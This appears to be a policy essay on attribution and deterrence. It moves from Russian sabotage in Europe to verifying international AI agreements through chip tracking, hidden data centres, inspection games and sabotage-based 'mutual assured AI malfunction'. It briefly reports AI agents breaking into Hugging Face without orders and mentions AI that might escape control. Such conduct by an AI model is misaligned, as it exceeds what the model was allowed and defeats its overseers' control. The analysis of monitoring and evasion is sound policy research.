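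Two Polish cases suggest that faster attribution alone does not bring a harsher response. Poland took a year to blame Russian intelligence for the fire that destroyed a Warsaw shopping centre in May 2024, and then closed the Russian consulate in Kraków. Within days of a railway explosion in November 2025, it blamed Russian intelligence and imposed a similar penalty, closing the consulate in Gdańsk. Two cases cannot prove this, but they fit the view that something other than attribution limited the response.

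Fear of escalation is a plausible explanation. Some allies want a restrained response because they worry about provoking Russia, while others do not want to wait for the next attack, according to InternetUA's *Війна наближається до кордонів НАТО* (2026). The allies also disagree about cruise missiles, which Lynn notes can be traced to whoever launched them. Poland has asked them to consider shooting down Russian missiles and drones over Ukraine before they reach NATO airspace, but Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said there was no agreement. Weak attribution cannot explain this disagreement, though the allies may still doubt whether a missile that enters Poland was meant to go there.

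Fear of escalation can also look like a demand for better evidence. Suppose an ally would gain 2 units by punishing Russia if it is guilty and lose 6 if it is innocent. Under the retaliation rule, the ally needs to be more than 75 per cent sure of Russia's guilt. If it expects to lose a further 1.5 through escalation after any reprisal, the gain falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 7.5, so it needs to be about 94 per cent sure. If it expects to lose more than 2 through escalation, even certainty would not justify a reprisal. When an ambassador asks for clear attribution, the government may therefore fear war as well as doubt the evidence.

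Penalties seldom reach the sponsor because the work is divided among police, courts and armed forces. When a court jails an arsonist, the service that hired him can hire another. The owners of the Estlink 2 power cable are claiming about €105 million from the three officers of the Eagle S, who are unlikely to have that much money. Delay matters less, since a quick conviction of the crew would have hurt a sponsor little more than a slow one.

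On this evidence, doubt about the sponsor is the main obstacle in the ship cases. In the arson campaign, the main obstacles are fear of escalation and a habit of punishing the people who carried out the attacks. The formal model by Vonk and colleagues cannot show which obstacle matters most, because it has a single defender and so leaves out disagreements among allies.

Deterrence may also be preventing larger attacks. Russia has not openly attacked a NATO member, and most of the sabotage has been small enough for the police to handle. The senior NATO official saw "zero" evidence that the campaign had reduced support for Ukraine. If Russia keeps attacking for so little gain, it probably expects the consequences to be minor.

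### Collective attribution and other remedies

Analysts at the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington and the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn have proposed remedies that include collective attribution, lower standards of proof for milder responses, and deterrence by denial.

Collective attribution means that several governments pool their evidence and name the culprit together. They can be surer about a campaign than about any one incident in it. Suppose there are 20 fires, each with a 70 per cent chance of being Russian sabotage. A government that needs to be 90 per cent sure of Russia's guilt before retaliating could not retaliate for any single fire. But if the chances are independent, it can be 98 per cent sure that Russia was behind at least ten. The calculation fails if all 20 judgements rest on the same mistaken assumption, for example that any fire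 at a company that supplies Ukraine is probably sabotage. The penalty must also grow with the number of attacks, or Russia would lose nothing by starting another fire.

Agreeing on the response is harder. If each of NATO's 32 members had an independent 95 per cent chance of supporting a given reprisal, all of them would support it only 19 per cent of the time. A group of eight would agree 66 per cent of the time. A reprisal that required all 32 members to agree would therefore have to hurt Russia more than three times as much as the smaller group's to deter it equally well. In practice, allies influence one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a single firm opponent is enough to block a consensus.

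Atlantic Council's *NATO shouldn't wait for consensus to counter Russian attacks* (2026) notes that some allies are moving their defences forward despite the disagreement. According to EconoTimes' *NATO Should Not Wait for Consensus to Counter Russian Attacks* (2026), the Atlantic Council piece argues that NATO should support responses by individual members and voluntary coalitions. However, Russia could retaliate against the few countries that took part.

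Requiring less proof for milder responses is consistent with the retaliation rule. There is little risk that mild options will crowd out harsh ones, since most European governments have had no harsh response to replace. But a mild penalty may be too small to deter an attack. If a sponsor gains 3 units from an arson attack and loses 2 from an expulsion, even certain punishment will not deter it.

Denial does not require knowing who gave the order. Patrols, spare cables and quick repairs reduce the damage from careless crews as well as from saboteurs. The Fitburg crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline but damaged only two cables. The court put this down to chance, so it is not evidence that better patrols worked. The Eagle S case is a better argument for patrols. The ship cut four cables in about three hours after the authorities first called, and a patrol able to stop it within an hour would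 probably have saved some of them.

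## Verifying agreements on the conduct of AI

European governments have to judge each act of sabotage after it has happened. States could instead agree beforehand on what counts as a breach and what will follow from one. They would still need verification, the gathering of evidence on whether the parties are keeping the agreement. For AI, nearly all of this has been proposed but not put into practice. In the summer of 2026 the United Nations brought its 193 member states together for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, one of several meetings covered in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

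### Rules on development and rules on use

A rule on AI development might forbid training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Training on that scale takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a large building with its own cooling plant. The building has an owner and is in a particular country, so inspectors who find it know whom to question.

If a rule on using AI forbids AI-run attacks on power grids, the evidence of a breach is the attack itself, and the victim has to trace it back to the culprit. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that robust agreements on making cyber weapons are infeasible, because states can develop and stockpile them in secret. They estimate that nobody could verify rules on computing in data centres today, but that five years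 of serious effort would make it possible. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would be hard to verify even then.

Harack and colleagues also explain why the use of AI is generally harder to monitor than its development. People run models in many places and on many kinds of equipment, and what they type is often private or secret. A small amount of use can do great harm, so a monitor would have to examine a large share of all use. The same request can also be legitimate or criminal depending on who makes it. For example, a power company's testers and an attacker could both ask a model to look for flaws in the company's software.

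An example with invented figures shows how the difficulties multiply. Suppose a victim notices 80 per cent of attacks on its grid, can prove in half of those that AI ran the operation, and can name the sponsor in half of the proven cases. It can then prove a breach and name the sponsor in only 20 per cent of attacks. In the Taiwan case of July 2026, investigators had the attackers' own files and still could not tell which model the attackers had used. A ban on attacking power grids by any means would remove the need to prove that AI was involved and raise the figure to 40 per cent. Negotiators who want to protect the grid might therefore do better to leave AI out of the rule.

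A data centre's location is weaker evidence of who is training a model when the chips are rented, because the customer may be in another country. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that splitting a training run across several firms or countries creates another attribution problem.

### What the proposals would detect

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assume that each party declares what it has done with its AI chips. A monitor then has to check four things:

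1. The declared models and their outputs came about as the party says.
2. Those models have the properties the rules require.
3. The party has declared all the work done in its known data centres.
4. It has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

They describe six sources of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four.

| Source of evidence | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
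|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A log of what each chip ran | Unsolved technical problems; the chips' makers may not be trustworthy |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data that does not match the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Computing that the declared work does not account for | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
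| Whistleblowers | Any breach that staff know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent stories | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Any breach, including hidden sites | Outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

A party that cheats will choose the breach that is hardest to detect. If the monitor would catch 90 per cent of false declarations and of undeclared work in known data centres, but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, it will build a hidden data centre, and the whole system is about 30 per cent effective. Baker and colleagues also warn that, without much more research, determined states could get round the chip features, taps and sensors.

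Governments and companies will not let a rival read their models and data, so Harack and colleagues propose a way to check a computation without seeing it. While a data centre runs, its hardware produces a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of code and data. The string does not reveal the contents, but it will not match if someone later substitutes different ones. The owner then takes the real code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. The monitor's tests run there, and only the verdict comes out. Some existing chips can produce these commitments. Harack and colleagues think separate devices attached to the network might take as little as several months to design and install.

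Simpler methods could start sooner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that more physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras almost immediately, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of that report. Large-scale inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026).

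An agreement between only two states would probably have no separate agency to carry out inspections. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in past two-party agreements. Each government then has to convince its allies with its own evidence about a rival.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, considers it a category error to apply arms control to AI, because arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on industrial strength. The proposals partly address this objection by counting chips and computing power instead of AI systems. But as training methods improve, the same computing power produces a more capable model, so a party could stay within the limit and still build what the limit was meant to prevent. Daley accepts this and defends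 computing power only as a near-term warning sign.

### How small a site can hide

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail. It measures sites in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual on so small a building |
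| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellites can find most of the largest data centres if nobody is trying to hide them. Evidence on how large a site must be to be found is thin and comes from one open study, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. If owners hide their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines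 whether heat, sound or images would reveal chips on the seabed.

Some proposed limits apply to computing clusters far too small for satellites to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten read *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, as requiring monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s. To find sites that small, the parties would have to rely on tracking new chips from the factory and on reports from people who know about them.

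The same draft would restrict research as well as training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check compliance, from whistleblowers to software that reviews a laboratory's code. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s provide, an amount that is effectively undetectable. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes much more computing power and is easier to notice. A ban on small experiments therefore has the same weakness as a ban on AI-run attacks, because neither activity requires a building that would reveal who is responsible.

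### The inspection game

Game theorists study monitoring with inspection games, in which one player may break a rule and an inspector with imperfect evidence decides whether to act. Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of breaches and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years in which a party complies. The table shows what happens over 1,000 yearly checks.

| | One party in ten cheats | One party in fifty cheats |
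|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 100 | 20 |
| Alarms after a breach | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49 |
| Chance that an alarm means a breach | 64% | 25% |

The monitor is equally good in both columns, but an agreement that works well will produce mostly false alarms.

If every alarm leads to a sanction, a breach raises the party's risk of punishment from 5 to 80 per cent, or by 75 percentage points. The threat therefore deters any breach that would gain the party up to 75 per cent of what it would lose from the sanction. If only half of the alarms lead to a sanction, this limit falls to 37.5 per cent.

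The other parties may well hesitate to act on an alarm that is probably false. Suppose that a breach gains a party 30 units, a sanction costs it 100, and the others impose a sanction only when they are at least 60 per cent sure that it has cheated. As in the North Korean example, the equilibrium involves some cheating and some punishment. The party breaks the agreement in 8.6 per cent of years, so an alarm is right exactly 60 per cent of the time. The others respond to 40 per cent of alarms, so cheating breaks even. The next table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

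| Change | Years with a breach | Alarms that bring a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 40% |
| The sanction costs 200 instead of 100 | 8.6% | 20% |
| The monitor catches 96% of breaches instead of 80% | 7.2% | 33% |
| False alarms fall from 5% to 1% | 1.8% | 38% |

Doubling the sanction does not reduce breaches, because the other parties then use it half as often. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about crime and the police in 1989. A harsher sanction may even increase breaches. If it made a mistaken punishment so damaging that the other parties wanted to be 75 per cent sure of a breach before acting, breaches would rise to about 16 per cent of years.

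Cutting false alarms to a fifth removes almost four-fifths of the breaches, while detecting nearly all breaches helps only a little. False alarms matter so much here because alarms are rare and the other parties need to be fairly sure before they act. A monitor that caught only 30 per cent of breaches, however, would detect too few to deter cheating. Even if every alarm brought a sanction, cheating would raise the party's risk of being sanctioned by only 25 percentage points, too little to outweigh a gain of 30.

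Parties that could bind themselves in advance would do much better. If they all agreed to impose a sanction after a randomly chosen 41 per cent of alarms, no party would gain by cheating and breaches would stop. Every sanction would then fall on an innocent party. With 20 parties, there would be two such sanctions in a typical five years, and governments would have to accept that when they signed. The cartel in Green and Porter's model similarly accepts price wars when no one has cheated, because the threat of them deters cheating.

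### What to do after an alarm

Much of the verification literature covers detection but not how to respond to it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response unspecified, and Harack and colleagues put most enforcement outside their scope. Baker and colleagues propose a series of escalating responses to ambiguous findings. The monitor first asks for clarification and then investigates the suspicious site or staff more closely. If doubt remains, it may look at material it would not normally see. In an emergency, it can demand that the suspected party switch off some or all of its AI computing during the investigation. The other parties can also impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that nobody gains by committing many small, ambiguous breaches.

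A closer investigation acts as a second test. When one party in fifty cheats, 16 of the 65 alarms are right. If the investigation confirms 80 per cent of real breaches and 5 per cent of false alarms, about 13 real breaches and two or three mistakes remain, and confidence that an alarm is right rises from 25 to 84 per cent. If a sanction follows every confirmed alarm, the threat deters breaches that would gain the cheat up to 64 per cent of the loss the sanction imposes. That is less than the 75 per cent from punishing every alarm, but more than the 37.5 per cent from punishing half of them at random.

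The second test has to use different evidence from the first, which is a good reason to want several of the six sources, provided the parties combine them sensibly. Suppose each source independently detects half of all breaches and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of compliant years.

| | An alarm from one source is enough | Two sources must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches caught | 98% | 89% |
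| False alarms in compliant years | 11% | 0.6% |
| Chance that an alarm means a breach, if one party in fifty cheats | 15% | 76% |

If sources were added without changing the rule, the monitor would almost never miss a breach, but most of its reports of a breach would be wrong. In practice, the sources would be less independent than assumed here, because a state that cheats will try to deceive all of them at once.

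Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. Arms control offers some support for this. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one. Inspections may never happen if a state has to demand them of a rival, so negotiators could have certain alarms trigger them automatically.

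Fast detection matters more for AI than for most weapons, because discovering a forbidden training run after the party has copied the finished model is too late to prevent anything.

Agreeing on how much doubt to tolerate will also be hard. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. As Daley recounts, neither number came from the science, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, made worse because monitoring can also be used for spying. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, which will leave more doubt, and opponents of the agreement will use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

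### What carries over from deterrence

Baliga and colleagues connect their model to inspection games but do not apply it to AI agreements, so the rest of this comparison is inference.

A state that breaks a rule on AI development has little chance of another state being blamed for it, since a secret data centre on A's territory does not look like B's. Misplaced blame is a serious problem for rules on use, and the attacks that cause it can come from states outside the agreement. Suppose that party A breaks a ban on AI-run attacks twice a year and the evidence points to A in 80 per cent of those cases. State C, which never signed, attacks 20 times a year, and a tenth of its attacks look like A's. The evidence will then point to A between three and four times a year, and will be right only 44 per cent of the time. A ban with few members may therefore be hard to enforce even among the members.

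The danger in the Iranian example also applies to rules on how AI is used, because newly detected intrusions may be mistaken for A's. It does not arise when the monitor finds more data centres.

The North Korean example had only one suspect, so its lesson applies to data centres. If secure chips occasionally produce conclusive proof of a forbidden training run, inspectors may stop acting on odd power readings alone, and the inspected party may cheat more. The parties could avoid this by agreeing in advance to keep investigating odd power readings after they install the chips.

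### When the violator is not a government

States sign agreements, but companies own most of the data centres, and almost anyone can run an AI agent. Scher distinguishes three kinds of actors that might violate research limits: covert state projects, well-known companies that mostly obey the law, and scattered researchers with few resources. Inspectors can visit the companies, but they would struggle to find out that the covert projects and scattered researchers exist.

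For private groups, negotiators can avoid the test of effective control, which Malik and colleagues call exacting, by making governments responsible for preventing violations. The draft agreement that Scher works from requires each party to prohibit and prevent the forbidden research. If a company did that research anyway, the issue would be whether its government had done enough to stop it, and accusers would not have to prove who gave the orders.

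The parties to an agreement could also make cooperation a duty. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear agreements, inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that the parties can define refusal as a breach in itself. After an attack by AI agents, a similar rule might require a party to make its AI companies search their logs within a few days of a request, perhaps using the method of Chocron and colleagues. Detecting a refusal takes no forensic skill, but a government could still hand over false or incomplete records.

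Someone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and any trace that identifies the model will point to the company that lost it. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping all copies of a sensitive model in a few secured places and having monitored data centres run only models they recognise. But they cite a RAND study that found few if any institutions able to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. The second measure would not stop a state that stole a model, because it would run the model in its own unmonitored data centre.

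Open-weight models cannot be confined in this way, since anyone may hold a copy. An agreement could restrict which models developers release in future but could not recall the ones already published. For attacks with those models, the parties would have to rely on ordinary attribution and on deterrence by denial, such as better protection for power grids.

A sanction cannot deter an attack that nobody decided on, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by agents acting without orders, but it can make governments and companies more careful. It can also make them hide accidents. Suppose a state faces a penalty of 100 if others discover that agents from its territory caused an attack, but only 20 if it reports the attack first. It is then better off reporting whenever it expects more than a 20 per cent chance of discovery. But a state that would gain 30 from a deliberate attack could launch one,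 blame it on a runaway agent and accept the penalty of 20. The parties would therefore have to reserve the lower penalty for states that hand over the agents' instructions and logs, and inspectors would have to be able to tell real records from forged ones.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that needs no agreement. If one state came close to building an AI system that would let it dominate the others, or that might escape its control, rivals would sabotage the project. Expecting this, no state would try. The three called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and argued that it already describes the position of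 the leading AI powers. Rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and in the extreme case bomb data centres.

The threat of sabotage works more by denial than by punishment, because sabotage itself stops the project. The saboteur can usually tell from the site whose project it is, but it also needs to notice the project in time, judge its purpose correctly, and be able to stop it.

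It also has to stop nearly all such projects, because dominance is so valuable. Suppose dominance is worth 1,000 units to a state and an attempt uses resources worth 100. If rivals would detect and stop the project 80 per cent of the time, the attempt still brings an average of 200 and is worth making. To deter it, rivals would have to stop it more than 90 per cent of the time or add a penalty. Threatening a penalty would require the usual willingness to retaliate.

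High stakes also make mistakes more likely. Suppose a state thinks it would gain 900 by stopping a real bid for dominance and lose 100 by attacking a harmless project. Under the retaliation rule, it should strike once it is 10 per cent sure. In the inspection example with one cheat in fifty, an alarm means a 25 per cent chance of a breach, so this state would strike after every alarm. It would be wrong three times out of four, and the states it wrongly attacked would regard the strikes as unprovoked.

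The target, in turn, has to work out who sabotaged it, if anyone did. Large training runs often fail without sabotage. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3. A saboteur could hide among such faults and escape retaliation, as the makers of Stuxnet did for a time, but then the target would blame its equipment, repair it and carry on. Sabotage meant as a warning has to be recognisable as sabotage, which invites a reprisal.

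In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objected that rivals cannot watch one another's progress well enough. He argued that chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, that a breakthrough could come too fast to stop, and that more aggressive spying could itself cause a crisis. Later work on verification partly supports this objection. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, so a rival would probably know where the largest projects are. But Baker and colleagues stress that locating a data centre is far from knowing what its chips are doing, and the research that leads to a breakthrough may leave no visible trace. Sabotage may also only delay a project, since a state can keep copies of a half-trained model elsewhere and disperse or bury its next data centre.

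Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that AI companies are poorly protected against spies, so rivals can learn a good deal about their work, and that deterrence does not need perfectly clear red lines. The red line they stress is AI that carries out AI research largely by itself. The point about spies is plausible today, but it makes deterrence depend on bad security. Companies that protected their models from thieves would also hide their progress from the states that are supposed to be watching it.

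The original proposal included ways to make the standoff safer, such as building data centres away from cities, making clear which actions would bring which response, and letting rivals check one another's projects. Agreed checks would help most by reducing mistakes. If they cut the false alarm rate in the example from 5 to 1 per cent, a state that struck after every alarm would be wrong about three times in eight instead of three in four. But Daley doubts that a state would accept monitoring if it expected a short lead to bring a lasting advantage, and rivals would have most reason to fear that state's project.
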